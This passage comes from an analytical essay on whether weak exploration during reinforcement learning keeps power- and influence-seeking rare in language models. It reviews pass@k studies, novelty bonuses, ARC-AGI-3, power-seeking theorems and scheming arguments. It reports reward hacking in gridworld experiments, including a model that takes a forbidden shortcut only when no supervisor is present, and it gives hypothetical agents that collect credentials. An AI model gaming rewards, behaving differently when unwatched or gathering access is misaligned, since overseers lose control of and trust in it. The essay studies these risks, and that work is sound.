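For example, a model can often tell which of two decimals is larger by comparing their digits from left to right, but to tell whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0, it has to do the addition first. Here, comparing digits would be the easy method and calculating the hard one. Bu and colleagues assume that easy methods correctly answer more of the questions of a given type. Under that assumption, the easy method's next step has the larger advantage at the point where the methods diverge, so training keeps shifting probability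 towards it.

They prove that, without a KL penalty, this process can push the probability of every hard solution arbitrarily close to zero if training lasts long enough and the type of question also has an easy solution. The model then fails on questions that only a hard solution can answer, as happened with the second problem in the two-problem example. Leaving out easy questions or adding a KL penalty helps preserve the hard solutions. Exploration can therefore improve pass@k without finding anything new, by stopping the model from forgetting what it could already do.

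The proof assumes that the policy in the Markov chain chooses its next step knowing only the type of question, not the particular numbers in it. The policy can't learn to compare digits when that works and calculate when it doesn't, so it has to favour one method throughout. This is a strong simplification, because a real language model reads the whole question and can learn when each method applies. Bu and colleagues caution against applying their results directly to large models. The proof shows how rare solutions could disappear, but the small losses in Wu and colleagues' table suggest that the effect is usually much weaker in practice.

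The Markov chain also assumes that RL can't create new steps, so it can't be evidence for that claim. It explains the losses better than the gains. The controlled experiments on pretraining are more informative about the gains.

### Rare is not impossible

A pass@k score can't show that a model is incapable of a behaviour. If a behaviour fails to appear in 8,192 independent attempts, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its probability is below about 1 in 2,700 per attempt. At that rate, a behaviour that could occur in any rollout would appear nearly 2,000 times in a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. So a behaviour that the pretrained model never showed in testing could still occur often in training.

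Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that RL can't bring a sufficiently improbable solution within reach. They show that penalizing failures can multiply the probability of an unsampled solution by at most e^(2*ηTK*), where *η* is the size of each training step, *T* is the length of the solution and *K* is the number of steps. If the starting probability is close enough to zero, it stays negligible after being multiplied by any finite factor. But for a particular starting probability, the factor may be large enough to allow practically any increase. If *η* is 0.001 and both *T* and *K* are 1,000, for example, it is e^2000. The proof also leaves out what a model learns from other prompts, which is how it improves on held-out tasks.

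The experiments are also limited in scope. Apart from Ring-Zero, the models with known sizes in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the pretrained versions. Most of the tasks are short problems that a model answers in one go, without acting and seeing the results. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer interaction with an environment might let RL find things it doesn't find in single answers. An agent that works for hours gets into situations that no pretrained model has encountered, even if each of its actions is ordinary.

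This last point matters because a plan can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the plan about once in a million attempts. If training on other tasks raises each step's probability to 90 per cent, the model completes the plan 12 per cent of the time.

Wu and colleagues think something like this explains many of the gains they did find. In graph colouring, for example, where a model must give connected points different colours, the starting model could often make the right local moves but rarely combined them into a complete solution. RL made complete solutions more frequent. They take this as further evidence that RL only amplifies what is already there, and in a sense it is. But a plan for gathering credentials could also consist of familiar steps, such as listing files, reading them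 and saving a password for later. A pretrained model may be good at each step and still almost never combine them.

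## Novelty bonuses for language models, and exploration within a task

In the argument from limited exploration, animals seek out the unfamiliar, while language models mostly try what they were already inclined to try. This difference is shrinking for two reasons. Some researchers now add rewards for variety to RL fine-tuning, so that models explore more during training. Models have also become much better at in-episode exploration (investigating their surroundings during a task), which training can teach without rewarding novelty.

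### Scoring a rollout for novelty

The diner's bonus depended on counting visits, but counting doesn't work for text because almost every long response is new, if only in its wording. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), Tuyls, Foster and colleagues use the model's internal representations to decide which differences matter. At each point in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, from which it predicts what comes next. Two solutions that use the same method in different words tend to have similar hidden states.

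Their method adds a bonus to GRPO:

1. The model writes a group of rollouts for a prompt, as usual.
2. The algorithm averages the hidden states across each rollout and compresses the result into a shorter list of numbers, *h*.
3. It gives each rollout a bonus that is large if its *h* points in a direction that few others in the group share.
4. It adds β times this bonus to the checker's score, and the GRPO step continues as before.

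The bonus for rollout *i* is:

bonus_i = h_iᵀ M⁻¹ h_i, where M = λI + Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ

The matrix *M* records how much of the group points in each direction, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose each *h* has only two numbers and λ is 1. Seven rollouts solve a problem with algebra and have the vector (1, 0), while the eighth tries a diagram and has the vector (0, 1). *M* then has 8 and 2 on its diagonal, so each algebra rollout gets a bonus of 1/8 and the diagram rollout gets 1/2.

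The bonus's effect depends on whether any rollout in the group succeeds. If all eight fail, their rewards differ only in the bonus, so the diagram rollout gets an advantage of 2.65 however small β is. If one of the algebra rollouts succeeds and β is 0.1, the failed diagram rollout gets an advantage of −0.28, compared with −0.39 for the failed algebra rollouts. The bonus therefore has the most influence on problems that the model always fails, from which it learns nothing under ordinary GRPO.

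The algorithm compares each rollout only with others in the same batch and keeps no record of earlier ones, so this isn't quite a novelty bonus like the ones proposed for dopamine. A rollout can be rewarded for differing from the rest of its batch even if the model has produced similar rollouts many times before. Rewarding variety within a batch may or may not lead the model to do anything it has never tried.

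Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without training, using it to pick a small, varied set of answers from a large pool. On four sets of maths and coding problems, a 14-billion-parameter model needed less than half as many picks to reach a correct answer as with random picking. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, presumably because their hidden states didn't reliably reflect which answers really differed. The bonus also failed to help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, and Tuyls and colleagues suspect this is because incoherent answers look novel too.

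Tuyls and colleagues then used the bonus to train a 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME competition problems, it did as well with 80 attempts as a model trained with ordinary GRPO did with 256. The bonus prevented the usual fall in pass@k at large *k* but slightly lowered scores at small *k*. The original model assigned lower probability to the bonus-trained model's answers than to its own, and higher probability to those of the model trained with ordinary GRPO. This is some evidence that the bonus moved the model away from its starting point, though an answer can also be improbable because of odd wording rather than a new idea.

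### Rewarding sets of attempts

Another approach is to score attempts as a set. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses the pass@k measure as the training reward. The algorithm samples a batch of rollouts, and every possible set of *k* of them scores 1 if it contains at least one correct answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithm calculates each set's advantage by comparing its score with the average over all the sets, as GRPO does for single rollouts. A rollout's advantage is then the average advantage of the sets that include it. A formula gives this result directly, so the algorithm doesn't have to score each set separately.

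With eight rollouts and sets of four, the advantages compare with those of ordinary GRPO as follows:

| Correct rollouts | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong | Pass@4: correct | Pass@4: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.52 | −0.17 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 0 | 0 |

When five of the eight rollouts are correct, every set of four contains a correct answer, so the model learns nothing more from the problem. Ordinary GRPO would keep making the successful method more probable. Pass@k training therefore updates the model more on hard problems, and it stops making the model's other methods less probable once the model can solve a problem fairly often.

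However, this reward doesn't measure variety. A wrong answer never gets a positive advantage, even if its approach is new. The model got worse when Chen and colleagues gave random wrong answers the reward for a correct one, though this might seem likely to encourage exploration.

Pass@k training helped a small model much more than a larger one. On a collection of puzzles, ordinary training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score from 4.7 to 12.9 per cent, while pass@k training alone raised it to 17.9. Pass@k training followed by ordinary training raised it to 30.8, though some of that gain could come from adding a second stage of any kind. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 46.8 per cent with the two-stage version, only slightly more than the 45.2 it reached with ordinary training alone.

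Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, reward variety directly. After the model has written its rollouts, a second language model sorts them by strategy, with instructions to ignore differences in wording. The algorithm again forms sets of *n* rollouts, but now the score of a set is:

score = (average reward) × (number of different strategies ÷ n)

A rollout's advantage is the average score of the sets that include it, minus the average score of all sets. Suppose three rollouts solve a problem with algebra and a fourth tries a diagram and fails. With sets of three, the all-algebra set scores 1 × 1/3, or 0.33. The three sets that include the diagram each score 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44. The failed diagram belongs only to these higher-scoring sets, so it gets a small positive advantage of about 0.03, whereas ordinary GRPO would have penalized it heavily. The correct algebra solutions get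 about −0.01 each.

Rewarding promising failures is useful because a new method often fails the first few times. A bonus added to the reward, like the one Tuyls and colleagues use, does this less as a model improves, because a novel failure has to compete with more successes. Orney and colleagues show that with a bonus of at most 0.5, a wrong answer can never earn an above-average reward once the model is right more than half the time. Poly-EPO has the opposite limitation, because it encourages new strategies only on problems that the model can already sometimes solve. If every rollout fails, every set has an average reward of zero and therefore a score of zero, however varied the attempts are.

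On competition maths with a 4-billion-parameter model, Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20 per cent. Ordinary GRPO and a version with an added diversity bonus both fell behind the pretrained model from about 32 attempts onwards. Orney and colleagues counted the different strategies among correct answers during training, and found that the number fell after about 200 steps under ordinary GRPO, stayed flat with the added bonus and rose with Poly-EPO. On two simpler tasks with unlimited correct strategies, such as splitting up a multiplication in different ways, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO. However, another language model did much of the counting, and the same kind of judgement determined the reward. Orney and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to exploit the judge, for instance by making ordinary solutions look different.

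These methods weaken the earlier reassurance that a model earning full marks with algebra gets no extra reward for breaking into the system that stores the answers. Under Poly-EPO, a successful break-in would count as another strategy, so including it in a set of similar solutions would raise the set's score. The model would still have to sample the break-in first, but training could then favor it for being different.

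At least one large developer has tried such a method on its own model. Several of Chen's co-authors work at ByteDance, and they tested pass@k training on an internal version of its Seed1.5-VL-Small, which answers questions about images as well as text. Across two tests, the model averaged 64.4 per cent on single attempts after pass@k training followed by ordinary training, compared with 63.7 per cent after ordinary training alone. This research experiment doesn't show that ByteDance trains its released models this way. The leading companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to know whether any of them rewards variety at scale.

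### How training can teach an agent to investigate

A model can also learn to explore within a task without a novelty bonus, provided that finding things out helps it succeed. Suppose an agent has to repair a program whose fault could be in any of ten files. In five of its eight attempts, it edits a file at random and fails. In the other three, it reads the error log first, finds the fault and succeeds. GRPO gives every action in the successful attempts, including reading the log, an advantage of 1.29. Reading the log brings no reward by itself, but it becomes more probable because it was part of successful attempts.

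The next program will have its fault somewhere else, so reading the log will still help the agent, but remembering which file to edit won't. Over thousands of varied tasks, the agent may learn a general habit of looking before it acts. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained simple foraging agents that learned to explore in much this way, because their surroundings changed between attempts. In a single fixed arena, they could have memorized a route.

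Short maths problems provide much less of this training, since everything the model needs is in the prompt or its parameters. Long tasks with tools provide a lot, because the agent can't know at the start what is in a database or on a web page. It is harder to say how much of current models' skill at investigation comes from such training. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after it trained on long interactive tasks, with as few other changes as possible.

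This kind of investigation differs from the monkeys' preference for advance information, which got them no extra water. An agent trained only on success has no incentive to learn things that don't affect its score. If its tasks limit the number of actions, it also has an incentive to stop investigating once it knows enough to succeed.

### Little Alchemy 2

Not long ago, most language models explored poorly within a task. Pan and colleagues tested five models on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines them to make new elements. The game has 720 elements, and only about 1.3 per cent of the possible combinations work. Each model had 500 tries, and the researchers compared the models' results with records from 29,493 human players.

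| Player | Average number of elements discovered in 500 tries |
|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9 |

OpenAI's o1 was the clearest exception, but DeepSeek-R1 also did better than people. Unlike the other three models, both are *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

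Pan and colleagues distinguished two strategies for choosing which elements to combine. A player can favour elements she has seldom used, which resembles the diner's bonus, or elements likely to lead to many others, which the researchers call *empowerment*. In the game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. People used both strategies. The weaker models relied almost entirely on the first, while o1 used empowerment more than people did. Raising the sampling temperature made models try more unfamiliar combinations but didn't make them use empowerment more.

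Empowerment resembles influence-seeking, since it means valuing something for the options it opens up. In this game, though, the players' assigned goal was to discover as many elements as possible, so o1 was choosing good means to that goal. The result shows that a model can recognise which things are useful for many purposes, but not that it would seek them in a task that didn't call for them.

The researchers also looked into why ordinary models did badly. In the larger Llama model, information about how often it had used an element was strongest in the second layer, and its choice was most predictable from the first layer. Information about empowerment did not peak until layer 72. The researchers conclude that such models decide before they have worked out which elements would be most useful. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, wrote long analyses of past tries and likely outcomes before each move.

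This is weak evidence that RL fine-tuning can teach exploration without a novelty bonus. The study didn't test one model before and after reasoning training, and the five models differ in many other ways. Guides to the game are also easy to find online, so some models may have learned some of the combinations in pretraining. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models do far better on a harder test.

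### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small video games that test whether an agent can work out what to do in an unfamiliar place. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or even the goal, so it has to learn them by trying things. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and each has at least six levels that build on one another.

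Acting at random doesn't help beyond the first level. The developers ran a random player for up to a million steps to make sure it couldn't complete the later levels by luck. The scoring also discourages random play, because it compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed. Thinking doesn't count as an action. An agent gets full marks only if it plays games it has never seen before at least as efficiently as people do.

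In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, although people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for two later models. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with one *harness* and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

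ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and ARC Prize regards it as the fair way to compare companies. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve the game, but the model has to choose what to write in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. For GPT-6 Astra, these features keep its private reasoning available from one move to the next and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

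OpenAI had complained about the difference in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and eventually dropped the oldest moves too, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra support this finding. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness. Keeping track of the game seems to have mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

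Memory matters so much because directed exploration requires a record of what the explorer has tried. A diner who forgot every meal would keep going back to the same bad restaurant, however curious she was. The low scores of earlier models therefore reflected both how much they could remember and how well they could explore.

Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates the recent progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

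Much of the success on these games can also come from a purpose-built system. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho, which scored 100 per cent in July, according to its developers. Tycho can have a working model of the game written as a computer program and use it to plan. It achieved that score on the public demonstration games, which developers can study in advance, whereas ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games.

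### Curiosity or competent search

At its highest effort on the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra solved the games with about half as many actions, on average, as the median person who finished each level. It used fewer actions than that person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. The model kept compact notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate test that let it write programs, it built models of the games and checked their predictions against what happened.

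This is excellent exploration in the sense that the model learned what it needed to know in very few moves. But an agent can do well on ARC-AGI-3 without being curious, if curiosity means wanting to find things out whether or not they are useful. The test may even penalize curiosity. Rosenberg's thirsty mice usually wandered off into the maze again after a drink, and an agent that did the same in ARC-AGI-3 would use up actions and lose marks.

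The hidden goal makes the question less clear-cut. The designers say that an agent has to choose what to aim for from "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". But ARC Prize also notes that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". Every game has a fixed way to win, and a model that has read about thousands of games will naturally look for one. Working out someone else's goal from a few clues is difficult, but it isn't the same as taking an interest in things that serve no goal.

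A better test of curiosity would give an agent extra time after it finished a task, in an environment full of things unrelated to that task. Researchers could then measure how much the agent investigated, and whether it would give up some of its score to do so, as monkeys gave up part of a reward for information. An agent that stopped as soon as it finished could still be very good at exploring anything relevant to its task.

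Competent search may matter more than curiosity for influence-seeking. An agent that needs access to a server will look for a way to get it, and a better explorer is more likely to find one. Some agents have already gone beyond the environments they were supposed to stay in, which requires skill at searching but not curiosity. Competent search leads most directly to narrow influence-seeking, in which the agent takes what its task requires. A curious agent would be more likely to come across access that it had no immediate use for.

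In-episode exploration also changes what a model encounters in training. When a model answers a maths problem, anything new has to come from its own sampling, whereas an agent investigating a computer system gets much of what is new from the system. For example, every rollout might begin with the same ordinary command to list the files in a folder, which any pretrained model would be likely to produce. If one of those files contains an administrator's password, the agent can find it without trying anything unusual.

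## The case that weak exploration keeps influence-seeking rare

An agent that lists the files in a folder may come across an administrator's password, but finding one password doesn't teach it to collect passwords wherever it goes. The best argument that training seldom teaches this habit combines narrow sampling with two other claims. The first is that language models get most of their competence from imitating people and only a little from reinforcement learning. The second is that reward covers a short period, so training doesn't reward a model for gathering things it could use only after that period ends.

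### Where the competence comes from

Steven Byrnes has made the first claim in the most detail. He still put the chance of doom at 90 per cent in a 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. He expects the danger to come from a different kind of AI, one that works more like a brain.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that random actions almost never achieve anything impressive, so if an AI system does, there must be an explanation of how it picked the right actions. He thinks a person picks an action because it is part of a plan, which she wants to carry out because of past rewards. He thinks a current language model's output is "99%" explained by the fact that a human would have written the same thing in similar circumstances.

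Byrnes considers this kind of imitation very unlike anything people do. Pretraining turns what a model reads directly into what it writes. Someone who hears a word learns to expect a sound, but to say the word she has to send commands to her mouth, and she does so only if she wants to. She may take up skateboarding if someone she admires does it, or avoid it if someone she despises does. A pretrained model copies both skateboarders without wanting anything. It therefore picks up people's ordinary decency along with their skills, and he thinks this is why current models mostly behave well.

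He illustrates the balance between imitation and reinforcement with figures that he calls "somewhat-made-up". They give the probability that a model answers a request for a difficult proof correctly after each stage of training. Converting them to bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability, gives the last column:

| Stage | Probability of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
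| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Training on human or AI preferences | 1% | 3.3 |
| RL with automatically checked answers | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining contributes about 156 bits and everything afterwards about 8, so pretraining's share is 95 per cent. Byrnes claims 99 per cent, but the conclusion is much the same. He adds that preference training uses far less computation than pretraining, and that developers often limit how far it can change the model. RL with checked answers uses more computation, but he believes most of it goes into generating attempts and relatively little into changing the network. He concludes that the later stages mainly favour some of a model's existing patterns over others.

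If this is right, influence-seeking should stay rare as long as it is rare enough in the pretrained model. The last two stages multiply the probability of a correct proof by 300. With the same boost, a habit of gathering credentials that started at one in a million would end at 3 in 10,000, but one that started at one in a thousand would end at 30 per cent, just as the proof does. The boost can also be larger than 300. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, the best policy made a rare behaviour more than 20,000 times as common.

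Bits are also the wrong measure of how much reinforcement learning could affect influence-seeking. The starting probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ is right for a text of only ten pieces, since by the earlier count there are 10⁵⁰ such texts. A real proof might take 300 pieces, so a realistic calculation would attribute thousands of bits to pretraining. But most of those bits go toward grammatical sentences and well-formed equations, which a helpful agent and a power-hungry one need equally. Once a model can write fluently, a single bit may be enough to decide whether it asks for access to a server or takes it without asking. So reinforcement learning could supply very little of a model's competence and still have a large effect on what the model uses it for.

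### How more reinforcement learning could erode the protection

Byrnes warns that the protection may not last. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into three kinds: behaviour that is nice and stays nice, behaviour that looks nice but would turn treacherous given the opportunity, and behaviour that is incoherent or bad-tempered. He thinks the first kind is much more common than the second because the model has learned from human writing. Preference training removes most of the third kind. The other two look the same to a grader, so the training leaves their ratio unchanged.

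RL with checked answers rewards success, however the model achieves it. Byrnes expects this to make treacherous behaviour more common relative to genuinely nice behaviour. He uses the term "exchange rate" for how much this ratio worsens as developers use RL to make the model more competent. Fixing buggy training tasks that reward cheating would make the ratio worsen less, but he doesn't know whether anyone can prevent the worsening entirely.

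This part of his case has little evidence. The proportions come from a schematic diagram, and his main evidence for the change is that heavy users have reported more lying and cheating by reasoning models than by earlier ones. Those reports could reflect the buggy tasks he mentions. A model that cheats on a coding test because cheating earned points in training isn't necessarily waiting for an opportunity to turn on people.

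How quickly any such protection erodes depends on how much reinforcement learning developers do, and Byrnes's account may be dated on this point. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* supports it with the pass@k experiments by Yue and colleagues, which used open models available by early 2025. A reader replied that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so conclusions from such papers may not hold for long. In the interview, Byrnes kept to his view but conceded that language models can now do more than he would have guessed beforehand, if pressed.

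Replying to readers of the 2026 essay, Byrnes uses a thought experiment to show where he thinks erosion leads. Millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and when the box is opened, they have invented new sciences, as humans did. To keep making progress, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that they would have to keep the ideas that worked, and that after enough centuries nearly everything they did would come from this selection and hardly anything from pretraining.

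### Why power helps with most goals

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a mathematical argument that keeping options open helps with most goals. If influence were useful for only a few unusual goals, reward would seldom favour it and narrow exploration would hardly matter. The paper also explains why a learner that explores badly may not keep its options open.

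Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he survives and can end the game with either an apple or a cherry. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Death | Apple | Cherry | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
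| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

A player who goes for the most points turns right in four of the six cases, because surviving leaves two endings available and dying leaves only one. Survival has no value in itself here.

The theorem extends this count to other decision procedures whose behaviour depends on a setting, such as a training algorithm whose result depends on the reward function. Let *A* be a small set of outcomes and *B* a larger one. The procedure is *retargetable* from *A* to *B* if, whenever a setting leads to *A*, shuffling the values in that setting can make it lead to *B*. If each setting that leads to *A* has *n* such shuffles, and the shuffled settings are all different, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to *B* as to *A*. In Pac-Man, *n* is 2, because one can swap the value of death with that of either fruit.

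The procedure doesn't have to maximize anything. For example, a player who picks an ending at random survives two times in three, however many points each ending is worth. But a player who always turns left isn't retargetable, because no change in the points will make him turn right.

Turner and Tadepalli say that a policy seeks power when it moves to situations from which an agent could do well at a wide range of goals. Their definition is close to the definition of influence-seeking used here, but it also includes harmless behavior such as staying alive in Pac-Man.

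### Leaving the first room

They then apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. The game is hard for reinforcement learning because rewards are far apart. The player starts in a room with a key, and other rooms contain swords, torches and amulets.

A perfect planner would pick the screen with the highest reward among all those it could reach after 1,000 steps. Far more of these screens are outside the first room than inside it, because each new room adds combinations of scores and items. If 1,000 were inside and a million outside, at least 1,000 times as many ways of assigning rewards would lead the planner to leave the room as would lead it to stay.

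Real learners have to find the exit before rewards outside the room can affect them. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, explores too weakly to learn to leave the room, so it would stay there even if its developers made a sword outside worth a thousand keys. Turner and Tadepalli therefore say that DQN isn't retargetable away from the first room.

Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it learns to get the key instead of the sword, the key must be worth more. Swapping their values would make it learn to get the sword. Go-Explore, which can explore the whole level and remember how to return to what it found, should be even more retargetable.

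This is probably the best theoretical support for the argument from limited exploration. Seeking power may earn more reward under most goals, but a learner that never comes across power can't learn from reward to seek it. Turner and Tadepalli gave a similar reason why the agents of 2022 were not dangerous: those agents "cannot learn such complex action sequences *at all*". But Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, because useful algorithms are ones that developers can direct to many tasks, and they expect sufficiently advanced algorithms to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

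That explanation is less convincing now that GPT-6 Astra finishes unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Pretraining also weakens the analogy between language models and DQN. DQN starts with no information about the game and has to find the exit by chance, whereas a pretrained model's training data may have included a guide to the game, so it could leave the room on its first attempt.

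We can also learn less from the theorem about any particular model than its title might suggest, because it counts settings, and developers don't choose settings at random. Turner and Tadepalli point out that if an agent gets a reward of 1 for being in its starting position and 0 otherwise, any reasonable algorithm will teach it to stay put. That remains true however many other reward functions would send it elsewhere. To predict a real system's behavior from the count, one would need to know which rewards developers are likely to use and which goals those rewards produce. Turner (2022) says in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that the share of settings leading to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake, but that share still doesn't account for which settings developers choose. Thorstad (2024) criticizes this whole family of results in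 *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

### Whether power pays off in time

Even a model that samples influence-seeking actions will learn them from reward only if they raise its score before the training update. If an agent copies a password that would be useful next month, the score for its current task can't reflect that benefit, because the update will happen long before then.

Suppose half of an agent's attempts at a two-hour repair include ten minutes spent collecting passwords that the repair doesn't need. If the wasted time lowers the success rate from 50 to 45 per cent, the average advantage is about −0.05 for the attempts that collect passwords and +0.05 for the others. The effect is small, but over thousands of training steps it would make password collection rarer. If the passwords helped with the repair, training would make collecting them more common instead.

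A short time limit discourages broad influence-seeking but not narrow influence-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli describe an extreme case, in which a player of Montezuma's Revenge will die unless he first climbs down a ladder. A procedure whose settings give a value to each first move, regardless of what follows, will usually pick one of the other four moves, and the player will die. Staying alive counts in a move's favor only if the procedure takes later outcomes into account.

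Developers have strong reasons to lengthen the period, because much of the work they want from AI takes weeks or months. If an agent runs a simulated business and is scored on its year-end profit, access it acquires in January can raise that score. The limit therefore protects a model trained on short problems much better than it protects one trained to manage long projects.

A model might also come to care about things beyond the period that reward covers. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith examines how this could happen. He calls the stretch of time that training directly pressures a model to care about the "incentivized episode".

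Byrnes thinks brain-like AI could easily develop goals that extend far beyond the rewards it has received. People can imagine a plan that takes decades, find its outcome appealing and start work on it, even if they have never been rewarded after such a long delay. His ten-year-old, for example, has a 30-year career plan. Byrnes also compares an AI system to a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and, as a result, wants to go to outer space.

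The career plan shows that a learner can have goals that reach far beyond its past rewards. It is weaker evidence that short-term rewards create such goals, because a child also has inborn drives and hears adults talk about their careers. Byrnes made the point about brain-like AI, and said his claims about RL with checked answers were weaker. For language models, the time limit is a real reason to expect that reward won't directly strengthen long-term influence-seeking. It gives much less assurance about how a model will generalize from what reward does strengthen.

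### When narrow exploration locks in the wrong strategy

Narrow exploration can protect against harmful strategies by keeping a model from finding them, but it can also keep the model from finding safe ones. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017 in which an agent moves around a grid. In some of the games, the agent trains on an *observed* reward, while a *hidden* reward measures whether it did what the designers wanted.

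In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a small course. It earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction, but it can also earn them by repeatedly stepping onto one arrow and back off. In Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The agent loses points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always includes the penalty.

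Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In Boat Race, all four learned to step back and forth. The two larger ones reached an observed reward of about 22, but a hidden reward near 0, compared with about 50 for an agent that completes laps. Çağatan and Zhao say the models never sampled the policy of completing laps, and attribute this to their "initial competence". A model that can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward immediately finds a strategy that works, and GRPO strengthens that strategy before the model has tried much else.

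They also tested Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, without training it on the games, and the result supports this explanation. The larger model completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24, slightly more than the trained models got from stepping back and forth. So the designers' scoring didn't reward the loop more than the laps. A learner that had tried both thoroughly would have had no reason to prefer the loop, and the trained models seem to have settled on it mainly because they found it first.

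The researchers tried several remedies:

- A variant of GRPO that gives credit to individual steps made no difference, since it had no examples of the better strategy to give credit to.
- A prompt that told the model to look for unexplored areas and question the obvious move led to more exploration in Absent Supervisor at first, but the model still ended up taking the forbidden shortcut.
- Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two didn't help it notice that it was repeating itself.
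- A small bonus for entropy had no effect, and one ten times as large made the model's output incoherent.

The last result fits the earlier distinction between varied wording and varied plans. To find the lap, a model has to commit to going round the course for many moves in a row, and making each piece of text a little more random doesn't produce that commitment.

The results for Absent Supervisor are harder to interpret. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models never discovered the safe route, but the 14-billion-parameter model's observed reward of about 40 seems too high for that. In the original game, reaching the goal earns 50 points, crossing the tile in front of the supervisor loses 30, and the supervisor is there half the time. An agent that always took the shortcut would average at most 35, even before step penalties. If the researchers kept this scoring, the largest model must usually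 have taken the long way round when the supervisor was present. Its hidden reward was about 15 points lower than its observed reward, as expected if it took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. On this reading, the model's exploration did find the safe route, and the fault was in the reward, which gave the model no reason to use that route unsupervised.

Training also did some good. Before it, the models scored close to the minimum on both rewards. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden reward rose from about −63 to 25, so it lost less reward for breaking the designers' rules and reached the goal far more often. Training opened a gap between the two rewards, but it didn't lower the models' hidden reward.

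Narrow exploration can do harm even when the observed reward is exactly what the designers want. In Island Navigation, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, and it loses a point for each step. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, because they lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering without finding the goal. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but other runs did not. In another game, Distributional Shift, all four models learned the task well, so early competence doesn't always lead to a bad habit.

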